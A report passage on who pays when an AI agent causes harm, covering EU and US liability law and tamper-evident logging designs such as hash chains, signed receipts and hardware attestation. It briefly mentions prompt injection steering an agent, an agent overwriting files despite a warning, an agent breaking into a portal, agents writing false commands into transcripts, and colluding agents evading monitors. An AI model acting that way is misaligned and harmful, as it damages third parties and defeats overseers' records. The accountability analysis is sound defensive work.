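The usual claim is for *negligence*, which requires the stranger to show that a company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. *Product liability* concerns the product instead of the company's conduct. In its strict form, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care.

*Vicarious liability* makes one party liable for another's wrong, as an employer is when an employee causes an accident at work. An employer could be liable in this way for an employee who gave the agent a careless instruction. Extending vicarious liability to the agent is harder, because software isn't a legal person and can't commit a wrong.

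Under *joint and several liability*, the stranger can collect the whole loss from any one of the liable companies, which can then claim contributions from the others. Where the law instead divides liability into shares, each company owes only its own share. An *indemnity* is a promise, usually in a contract, to cover someone else's loss. If the agent's maker has indemnified the manufacturer, the stranger can still sue the manufacturer, which can then recover what it paid from the maker.

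### Software as a product in EU law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product, and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that this includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud. The agent's maker therefore can't escape liability by arguing that it sells a service.

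A company can also count as an agent's manufacturer if it sells someone else's agent under its own name, or if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The directive's definition also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the first commercial use of such a product can count as putting it into service. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, advises that a company doesn't become a manufacturer just by using software internally. This is right for software the company bought, but a company that built its own sales agent shouldn't rely on it.

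The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A component may be a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, provided the product's maker integrated it or agreed to its integration. If an agent comes with another company's connector for customer records, both companies could be liable for a defect in the connector. But according to the recitals, a maker doesn't agree to an integration merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. An agent's maker therefore probably wouldn't be liable for every tool server a customer adds just because the agent supports MCP.

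Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such a tool into a commercial agent can still be liable for the tool's defects.

The directive doesn't mention AI models separately from AI systems, but a model inside an agent is probably a component. The model's provider can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or from its maker's instructions. A cloud company that only rents out machines is harder to bring under the directive, which doesn't cover services as such.

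Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software or updates within their control, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce their liability. If hidden instructions on a web page had sent the agent to the stranger's server, the manufacturer could still owe full compensation, as long as the court considered the agent's weakness a defect.

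Updating an older agent may bring it under the new rules. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), products already on the market stay under the old law, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the directive.

### How a claimant gets at the evidence

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in stages:

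1. The claimant gives the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At the claimant's request, the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the defendant complies but the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for example because of its technical complexity, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

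A court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of it. The defendant can rebut these presumptions with evidence.

In an AI case, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes the claim hard to prove. The defendant may also have to create documents as evidence by compiling or classifying what it already has, so a court could order the agent's maker to turn its raw logs into a readable timeline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, reports that Belgium's government accepts that the disclosure rule goes beyond existing Belgian law.

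These orders come closer than anything in the AI Act to letting an injured person reconstruct what happened. But they apply only during a lawsuit, and only to evidence that a defendant still has. If the stranger sues only the agent's maker, the directive doesn't oblige the cloud provider to hand over its log. Whether a court can order that, and whether anyone can obtain evidence before suing, depends on national law.

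A maker that deletes its logs after a month may have nothing left to disclose a year later. Under the recitals, missing logging features count as a breach of safety rules only where the law requires those features, and the AI Act's postponed logging duties won't cover most office agents. A maker could decide that keeping few logs is safer. But without a log, it would struggle to rebut a presumption at stage 4 or to show that the model or the tool server caused the damage. A signed log would be harder for the other side to dispute than an unsigned one.

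An injured person has three years to claim compensation, starting only when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product came onto the market.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals can claim under the directive, although an insurer or someone else can take over an individual's claim. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work. It also covers lost or corrupted data, but only if the owner didn't use the data for work at all.

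If the agent destroys a private person's family archive, the directive lets that person claim the cost of restoring it. An architecture firm can't claim anything for lost drawings, and neither can a freelance photographer for lost pictures used both for work and in a family album. But the photographer could claim for a damaged laptop used for both, because the rules for physical property allow mixed use.

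The leak of pay figures in the original sales case is outside the directive too. The recitals distinguish the destruction of data from data leaks, and they exclude claims based solely on privacy breaches, discrimination or purely financial loss. The trade publication ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that companies selling agents under their own brand must pay for harm to people but not for lost money.

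The employees would have to use the GDPR. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach, including non-financial harm, and makes each responsible company liable for the entire damage. A company that handles data on another's behalf is liable only if it broke its own duties or departed from lawful instructions. The employees could therefore claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which could seek a contribution from the layout company if that company was also responsible.

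Where the directive does apply, liability is joint and several, and no contract can limit what the injured person receives. The companies can divide the cost among themselves under national law. When a manufacturer builds a small company's software into a product, the two can also agree that the manufacturer won't pass the cost of a claim on to the software company.

### Four countries, at least, have passed the law

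EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, another twelve countries had drafts, and seven had taken early steps. The firm knew of no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished too. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and that the official gazette published it on 27 October.

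That makes at least four of the 27 countries. The Netherlands and Slovakia were also close and may have finished during the autumn. Austria will almost certainly be late, because as of 4 December its government had published and consulted on a draft but had not sent a bill to parliament.

A directive doesn't normally create obligations between private parties until a country passes a law to implement it. In a country that misses the deadline, the family that lost its archive would have to rely on existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Januschewsky advises software companies not to plan on a delay.

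The national laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Finland, for example, won't let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Reed Smith adds that draft laws in Finland and Sweden may let claimants trigger the presumption more easily in complex cases. The directive doesn't expressly allow that, so courts may have to decide whether this is valid.

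### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people and companies bring fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, in some cases before a lawsuit began. Under certain conditions, they would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did.

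The presumption could have helped the architecture firm, but the disclosure rule would have helped only if the sales agent was high-risk. Without that directive, the firm depends on the negligence and evidence rules of the country whose law applies. It may have to prove exactly how one company's carelessness led to the upload.

The Hugging Face intrusion has revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted new liability rules to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which haven't taken effect.

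Kokalari has a point about adding laws before the existing ones have had a chance to work. But the AI Act mainly regulates conduct and lets authorities impose fines, which don't compensate victims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says lawmakers are concerned that neither individuals nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run harmful experiments. The Product Liability Directive doesn't fill that gap for a business such as Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it.

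### American statutes and cases

In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law and earlier court decisions. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that another company was at fault. The manufacturer and the agent's maker could therefore still blame each other, and would need the logs to do so.

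*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a vendor whose software helps employers screen job applicants. In 2024, a federal court in California ruled that Workday could be liable under discrimination law as the employers' legal agent (someone who acts on their behalf), because the employers had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025, the court let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The 2024 ruling relies on employment statutes that cover employers' agents, so its reasoning may not help the owner of an overwritten server.

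After a teenager's suicide, his mother sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against both companies to proceed, including a claim against Google as a component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not decide how much a component maker would have owed.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California hearing Amazon's case against Perplexity temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The judge found it likely that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month. If the judge's reasoning survives, a record of delegation would be less useful as a defence. The record could prove that a user had authorised an agent,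 but the agent's developer might also need the platform's consent.

### Contracts that cap liability and pass it on

Software contracts often cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the manufacturer pays $12,000 a year for its agent, this cap would limit its claim against the agent's maker to $12,000, even if the maker caused a much larger loss. Many contracts also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Courts may refuse to enforce these limits when the wrongdoing was deliberate or very serious.

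The agent's maker probably accepted a similar cap when it bought access to the model. Model providers' terms commonly make the customer responsible for how it uses the output, and may require it to indemnify the provider against third-party claims. The agent's maker then puts similar clauses in its contract with the manufacturer. The risk moves down the chain until it reaches a company that can't pass it on, usually the operator.

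Some operators pass liability to their own customers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent. A large bank can include this term in its contracts because clients want the service, and those who object can go elsewhere.

A liability cap in the contract between the manufacturer and the agent's maker limits what the manufacturer can later recover from the agent's maker. It doesn't reduce what either company owes the stranger, who signed none of these contracts.

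Reed Smith advises companies to check their contracts for indemnities and for access to the information they would need to defend a claim. Access deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an indemnity for defects in the agent is worth little to a manufacturer that can't obtain the log it needs to prove a defect.

### A loss of $100,000

Suppose the stranger is an American business and restoring its files costs $100,000. With every record available, a court would put 50% of the fault on the manufacturer, 30% on the agent's maker and 20% on the tool server's owner. The tool server's owner is insolvent and pays nothing. The agent's maker has the only useful log, which shows that the agent received a warning about overwriting files and went ahead.

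| Rule | The maker's log | Manufacturer pays | Agent's maker pays | Stranger loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Available | $62,500 | $37,500 | $0 |
| Joint and several | Missing | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Shares only | Available | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Shares only | Missing | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

In the joint and several rows, the stranger first collects everything from the manufacturer. Under the table's assumptions, the two solvent companies split the insolvent company's $20,000 share in proportion to their fault, so the manufacturer takes on $12,500 and the maker $7,500. If the $12,000 cap also applies to contributions, the manufacturer recovers only $12,000 and pays $88,000 in the end.

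The last row assumes that the court still puts half the fault on the manufacturer and leaves the unexplained 30% with the stranger. A court might instead divide all the fault between the two companies whose carelessness the stranger could prove. The manufacturer would then owe five-sevenths of the loss, or $71,429, and the stranger would lose $28,571.

The missing log saves the agent's maker $37,500 under joint and several liability, and $30,000 if each company owes only its own share. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but they usually don't penalise routine deletion before anyone has complained.

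Under joint and several liability, the manufacturer bears the financial loss that results from the missing log. This is a good reason to prefer the rule here, because the manufacturer has a contract with the agent's maker and could have demanded the log in advance, while the stranger could not. The drawback is that a company with 5% of the fault might have to pay all the damages because it is the only one with money. Many states have restricted the rule for this reason. California keeps it for financial losses, but for harm such as pain and suffering, each company pays only for its own share of the fault.

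### Who should pay

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) compares an AI system to an employee and argues that the person or company it works for should be liable. The operator chose the task, benefits from the work and is often the only company the victim can identify. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong advice about fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

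However, the operator may be a small business that can't inspect the model or correct the agent's design. If it pays for every failure while contracts cap its suppliers' liability, the suppliers have less reason to make their products safer.

Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) proposes instead to put the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. In the stranger's case, that might be the agent's maker, because adding one confirmation step to its product would protect all its customers, who would otherwise each have to build their own check. Identifying the right company after an accident is difficult, since it may require the complete trajectory and an expensive lawsuit. A legislature could assign the duty in advance, but the cheapest precaution for an upload may not be the cheapest for a payment.

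A third group of proposals focuses on the developers of advanced models. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* for strict liability, with punitive damages for near misses that reveal a risk of losses too large for any company to pay. These developers are few, and one improvement to a model can protect users of thousands of agents. This argument is strongest for dangerous abilities built into the model, but it is much weaker for the overwritten server, because a provider whose model runs on Bedrock doesn't receive the prompts and can't set the agent's permissions. Making the provider pay for every operator's mistake would also give it a reason to demand more of its customers' data.

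For ordinary business losses, it would probably work best to let the victim collect from the operator and let the operator recover from whoever could have prevented the harm. The victim wouldn't have to work out what each company did. But the operator would need contracts that give it the other companies' logs and don't cap its recovery at a small fraction of the loss.

The operator would also need enough money to pay, which is one argument for compulsory insurance. Lior (2022) argues in *Insuring AI* that insurers can spread losses and use premiums and policy conditions to encourage safer behaviour. An insurer could, for example, charge less to companies that keep complete logs. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, doubt that insurers reduce risk much in practice, because insurers often lack the data or the incentive. Insurers have little claims history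 for agents, and what they know about past losses may not apply to next year's models.

Insurers can also decline the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A manufacturer's ordinary policy may therefore not cover the agent. If the policy does pay, the insurer can usually take over the manufacturer's claim against the agent's maker, but it will need the same log to prove that claim.

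## Designs for records that other companies can check

If an agent's maker can escape part of its liability when the agent's log goes missing, it has a reason to lose the log and a similar reason to change entries in it. An outsider who later reads an ordinary log usually can't tell whether entries were removed or changed. Engineers have proposed several ways for outsiders to check a record without trusting the company that kept it. Most rely on *digital signatures*. A company signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that message.

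### A token for the user and the agent

An agent that uses an employee's login looks like the employee in other companies' logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) points out that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) connects the agent to a person by adding agent credentials to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most app permissions and shared logins.

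Standards bodies have since taken up both ideas. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, recommended that agents act under explicit delegated authority instead of posing as their users. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a project to demonstrate the use of existing identity standards with agents. IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* also builds on existing standards. Its March 2026 version (IETF's *AI-Auth*, 2026) gives the agent its own identifier and keeps the user's details for access decisions and audit trails. An IETF working group adopted the document and continues to develop it under a new name.

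WorkOS, which sells login services, explains how one draft puts the user and the agent into a single token. For the customer lookup in the sales case, the process would run like this:

1. The office software asks an authorization server for access to the customer records and specifies which agent will use it.
2. The employee approves that agent, and the server returns a one-time code.
3. The software sends back the code with a token that identifies the agent.
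4. The server checks that this is the agent the employee approved and issues an access token.
5. The customer-records server checks the access token and returns the data.

The main contents of the access token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://customer-records.example",
  "sub": "employee_417",
  "client_id": "office-app",
  "act": { "sub": "OfficeAgent" },
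  "scope": "customers.read",
  "exp": 1791212400
}
```

The first `sub` field identifies the employee, and `act`, short for "actor", identifies the agent. The authorization server signs the token, so the agent can't substitute another name.

A similar token for the file store would show whose request led the agent to open the pay table, because different employees asked for the sales report and the pay review. If one employee had asked for both, the token wouldn't show which request was responsible, because it contains a permission and an expiry time but not the task.

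When one agent passes work to another, a token that follows OAuth's token exchange standard can record both agents by nesting one `act` field inside another. The outer field would name the layout agent as the current actor, and the inner field would name the manufacturer's agent. Under the standard, the inner names are for information only, so a server must base its access decision on the user and the current actor. The inner names are therefore more useful to an investigator than to the server.

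The layout company also has to accept tokens from the manufacturer's authorization server. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing tokens were designed for one trust domain and a few hand-offs. Several proposals try to extend them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) builds on the `act` field, while *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) adds evidence of the user's consent. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) adds no new token fields. These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and a company that implements one draft may not be able to use tokens based on another.

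### Signing a web request

Tokens work when the receiving company already trusts the issuer, but a website that an agent visits for the first time has no such arrangement. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a way for agents to identify themselves to any website. When the sales agent posts its report to the distributor's portal, three things happen:

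1. The agent's software signs selected parts of the request. It adds headers with the signature, a list of the signed parts, an expiry time and a web address that publishes its public keys.
2. The portal fetches the keys from that address, unless it already has a recent copy.
3. If the signature matches a key, the portal can log the address as the agent's identifier and recognise it on later visits, even after the agent changes keys.

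A basic signature is weak evidence about the upload itself. It may cover only the portal's domain name and the address of the keys, in which case it is valid for any page, action or content sent to that domain. Anyone who copies the signature could reuse it until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours.

The signature can prove that the agent sent this particular document only if it also covers a *hash* of the document, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and requiring hashes would force agents to hold back data they could otherwise send immediately. Patton (2025) raised the concern that these signatures may be too weak unless tied to the encrypted connection that carries them.

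The web address may belong to the agent's maker instead of the manufacturer. Meunier and Major say a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. For privacy reasons, they also advise against keys that identify one person.

The design is meant for agents that identify themselves honestly to websites. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal could have sent unsigned requests, and an unsigned request is no evidence that its sender is hiding anything. But if an ordinary agent overwrites a stranger's files by mistake, a signed request gives the stranger a web address to start tracing the agent from.

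The draft became an IETF working-group document in September 2026. Some agents already send an earlier version of these signatures, but most would have to start signing their requests, since signed requests were rare in Staufer and colleagues' index.

### A three-entry hash chain

Signed requests help the company that receives them, but most of an agent's activity appears only in its operator's log. A *hash chain* makes changes to such a log detectable by calculating each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash.

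A toy hash that a reader can check by hand makes the method easier to follow. It adds up the letters of the entry, counting a as 1, b as 2 and so on, then adds seven times the previous hash and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

| Entry | Letter total | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. read sales | 84 | 7 × 0 + 84 = 84 | 084 |
| 2. read pay | 70 | 7 × 84 + 70 = 658 | 658 |
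| 3. post report | 162 | 7 × 658 + 162 = 4,768 | 768 |

Suppose the operator changes entry 2 to "read plan", which has a letter total of 71. The hash should now be 659, but the log still has 658, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. If the operator also changes that hash to 659, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash should now be 775.

The operator can avoid detection by recalculating every later hash. The log then contains 084, 659 and 775 and is consistent again. To catch this, a *witness* outside the operator's control must already have a copy of the number of entries and the last hash, here 3 and 768.

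| What the operator did | Hashes in the log | Is the log consistent? | Does it match the witness's copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 084, 658, 768 | Yes | Yes |
| Edited entry 2 only | 084, 658, 768 | No | Hash and count match, but the text doesn't fit them |
| Edited entry 2 and recalculated | 084, 659, 775 | Yes | No |
| Deleted entry 2 and recalculated | 084, 750 | Yes | No |
| Never wrote entry 2 | 084, 750 | Yes | Yes |

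In the last row, the witness received 2 and 750 from the start, so nothing looks wrong. The witness can also miss a deletion if the operator deletes the entry before sending the next copy. With hourly copies, the operator has up to an hour to do this.

The toy hash is easy to cheat, because "read yap" has the same total as "read pay". Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same SHA-256 hash.

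### Halo-record

*halo-record* is an open-source package that applies this method to agents. It calculates a SHA-256 hash from each record and the previous record's hash, starting from 64 zeros. Its developer, Brian Kuan, released it by June 2026, according to the public Python package index (PyPI, 2026). In a launch post, Kuan explained that companies can't check what a vendor's agent did with their data, because the vendor can edit its own logs (brian_kuan, *Show HN*).

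The package records tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. It can also import OpenTelemetry spans. It labels each record with how it was collected, so a customer can tell a directly captured call from one taken from another tool's log. It stores a hash and a redacted summary of the original arguments instead of the arguments themselves.

In the sales case, the manufacturer could test a suspicion about the pay table by writing out the suspected request in the same format, hashing it and looking for a match in the log. An outsider with the log might do the same with other guesses, so hashing protects long documents much better than short, predictable values.

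The project's slogan, a log that "the vendor runs but cannot edit", is true only with a witness the vendor doesn't control. According to the project's documentation, a vendor acting alone can delete a bad day's records and recalculate the chain, or never write a record at all. The witness receives only the count and the latest hash, so it doesn't see the customer's data. Zorz (2026) reports in *Halo-record* that Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service.

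Kuan told Zorz that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. In the project's demonstration, the user deletes a line from a log and the report flags the change. That tests the chain, but a harder test would be whether the recorder captures every action of an agent in daily use.

Kuan also cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for better logs. A hash chain would have protected whatever records the agents' operator had made. But some agents put false commands in their transcripts, and if the recorder had received one, the chain would have preserved it too.

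In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial platform of the same name that similarly puts OpenTelemetry traces into a hashed ledger. Hashing doesn't restore spans that sampling discarded or that another company never sent.

### Receipts signed by both companies

A missing entry is easier to detect if the other company in the call also has proof that the call happened. For the customer lookup, the two companies could exchange signed receipts:

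1. The manufacturer's software numbers its request, say 41, and signs the number with a hash of the request.
2. The customer-records vendor checks the signature and carries out the lookup.
3. The vendor returns the answer with a signed receipt that contains the hashes of the request and the answer.
4. Both companies keep the signed request and the signed receipt.

If either company later removes the lookup from its log, the other still has evidence of it, because the vendor holds the manufacturer's signature and the manufacturer holds the receipt. The sequence numbers also help an investigator who has only one log, since a jump from 40 to 42 needs an explanation.

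The method fails if both companies leave out the call. It can also fail at step 3 if the vendor carries out the lookup but never sends the receipt. The manufacturer would then have only its own signed request, which doesn't prove that the vendor received it. Neither company can fully protect itself against this without a third party.

The standard behind Meunier and Major's design also lets servers sign their responses, so companies wouldn't need new cryptography. But they would need to agree on what a receipt contains, and each tool server would have to issue receipts. The distributor's portal could also sign a receipt for every upload.

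Some proposals use a log kept by an outside party. In a draft submitted to the IETF, the agent's operator signs a record of each action and sends it to an independent custodian, which stores it and returns a receipt. The custodian can prove when it received a record, but the operator still chooses which actions to report. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common signed format for messages, tool calls and reasoning, which would let such a custodian accept records from different vendors' agents.

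### TRACE and evidence from the processor

Signatures show which key signed a record, but not whether the software using the key worked as promised. According to the June 2026 documentation for *cMCP*, a gateway for MCP tool calls, anyone with a software log's signing key can rebuild a valid chain afterwards. Its developers want to keep the key where even the operator can't reach it.

These designs use a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the operating system and the machine's administrator. The processor hashes the software loaded into the TEE and signs the hash with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. An outsider can check this signed hash, called an *attestation*, against the chip maker's published keys.

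TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for combining attestations and other facts about an agent in one signed record. OPAQUE, which sells this kind of protected computing, contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

*TRACE v0.1* gives a sample record for a payments agent. The table lists its main parts and what each would leave open.

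| Part of the record | Contents of the sample | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's identifier | Which person gave it the task |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the model's weights | Whether a remote provider really ran that model |
| Runtime | An AMD processor type and a software measurement | Whether the measured software has flaws |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and whether the software enforced them | Whether the rules were sensible |
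| Data class | "Confidential" | Which data the agent used |
| Tool transcript | A hash and the number of calls, here three | What the agent asked for and received |
| Build provenance | The service that built the software and a hash | Whether its source code was safe |
| Appraisal | The outside verifier and its verdict | Whether the verifier deserves trust |
| Transparency | An address in a public registry | Whether the operator left out other sessions |

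The processor measures only the software on its own machine, so its evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. If the model runs in a cloud, a gateway on the manufacturer's machine can't measure the model's weights, and the row for the weights would have to rely on a statement from the cloud or model provider.

AgenTrust's *cMCP* is a gateway that produces these records. It checks each tool call inside the TEE against the company's written rules, then allows the call, blocks it or removes part of it. It adds each decision to a hash chain. By default, it signs one record at the end of each session, but a company can have it sign one per call instead.

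The newer version of the record adds an entry for each call, with the tool's name, the class of data and the decision. For the pay table, it might show `read_file`, "confidential" and "allow". This is more useful than a count of calls, but it still omits the file's name. A distributor checking the record would also have to look at the mode, because in advisory mode the gateway logs a forbidden call but still lets it through. In software mode, the record has a signature but no hardware evidence.

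The customer-records vendor's server is outside the TEE, so the record can show that the gateway allowed the lookup, but not what the server did with it. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) lists coverage of the tool server as future work. Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer and one of TRACE's main advocates, so these admitted limits are credible.

### Whose hardware an outsider has to trust

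TRACE's first version supports Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual computer, and NVIDIA's H100 chip. Anyone who relies on a record has to trust the chip's maker, the low-level software beneath the TEE and whoever physically holds the machine. Siddique notes that TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access, extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

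That matters if the manufacturer runs the gateway on its own servers, because the manufacturer is the company the distributor wants to check. If the gateway ran in a cloud, the cloud provider would hold the machine instead of the agent's operator, and the distributor would have to trust the provider not to help the manufacturer cheat.

A genuine record can also describe a bad outcome. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) points out that TRACE doesn't establish that a model's decisions were correct, safe or legal, and doesn't record its internal reasoning. If the manufacturer's rules allowed the agent to read the pay table and post to the portal, the record of the leak would be valid and would mark every call as allowed.

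*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* uses the same hardware to support a narrower claim, that a particular open-source safety check ran before an agent answered. The paper implements the system for OpenClaw agents and evaluates the added delay and cost. Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, proposes attaching hardware evidence to signed records of each action and the authority behind it.

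### Specifications, prototypes and systems in use

TRACE's developers have tested their verification software with real evidence from an AMD machine on Microsoft's cloud and an Intel machine on Google's. Those tests show that the software can check genuine attestations, but not how often a gateway in a busy company would miss a call.

The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so the figure is a poor measure of how many companies use it. The project's governance is unsettled. The foundation first named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the official statements later no longer mentioned the coalition.

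| Design | Who has to adopt it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token with user and agent | Authorization servers and tool servers | The `act` field is part of a published standard; the rules for agents are drafts |
| Signed web requests | Agent makers and websites | Working-group draft; some agents use an earlier version |
| Halo-record | The agent's maker or operator, and an outside witness | Working software with early users |
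| Two-sided receipts | Both companies in every call | A design that could use an existing signature standard |
| Independent custodian | Operators and the custodian | Individual draft |
| TRACE and cMCP | The operator, on supported hardware | Early specification and a preview of the gateway |

Halo-record and TRACE, the designs that one company can adopt alone, mainly cover that company's side of each call. Two-sided receipts record more about the link between companies, but the manufacturer gets no benefit from signing requests until its vendors start signing answers. A large customer could require receipts in its contracts, but a small manufacturer would probably have to wait until its vendors offered them to everyone.

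### The sales report with every design in place

Suppose all the companies in the sales case adopt these designs and keep the documents behind the hashes. On the morning of the telephone call, the distributor can show that the document in its portal matches the hash in the signed upload. The file server's receipt shows that the agent opened the pay table with the token of the employee who wanted the sales report, which rules out the pay review as the reason. The layout company's receipt contains a hash of the figures it received, which the manufacturer can compare with its own copy to establish whether the pay figures were already among them.

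If the manufacturer had deleted its entry for the pay table, the file server's receipt and the witness's copy would both reveal the deletion. The investigator would no longer have to rely on any single company's account of what the companies exchanged.

Some things would remain invisible:

- The agent's reason for including the pay figures. The records cover its actions, and a signature on encrypted reasoning doesn't make the reasoning readable.
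- Whatever else the layout company did with the figures before it returned the document. Its receipt would look the same in any case.
- A connection that bypassed the gateway, for example from a script the agent ran, if the server at the other end issues no receipts.
- A call that both companies agreed to leave out.
- The employee's intention. The token shows which access the employee approved, but not whether the employee expected the agent to open the pay table.
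- What the distributor's staff did with the document after they opened it.
- The contents behind any hash, once the companies delete the original.

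## Proposals for who should hold and read the joined record

Signed receipts would let an investigator check what the companies in the sales case exchanged, but someone would still have to collect, join and read the records. The candidates are the operator, a gateway or cloud on the path, model providers that share signals with each other, an independent assessor, and a regulator.

### Visibility and shared infrastructure

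Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, compare three ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used:

- An *agent identifier* tells the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and may point to one particular agent. An attached "agent card" could add the agent's user, developer, permissions and test results.
- *Real-time monitoring* checks activity as it happens and can block it.
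- *Activity logs* record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation.

The paper assigns most of this work to the "deployer", its term for any company that runs an AI system, whether a bare model or a finished agent, and serves it to users. Such a company receives the system's inputs and outputs by default. In the sales case, however, the cloud provider runs the model, the manufacturer runs the agent, and neither receives the layout agent's prompts. The measures suit a product like ChatGPT Agent better, because one company runs both the model and the agent.

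Chan and colleagues also consider harm that can be seen only by looking at several agents together. If agents were colluding on prices, each agent's log might look normal, and a monitor would have to compare price movements across all of them. If the agents belonged to rival companies, someone would need data from each company.

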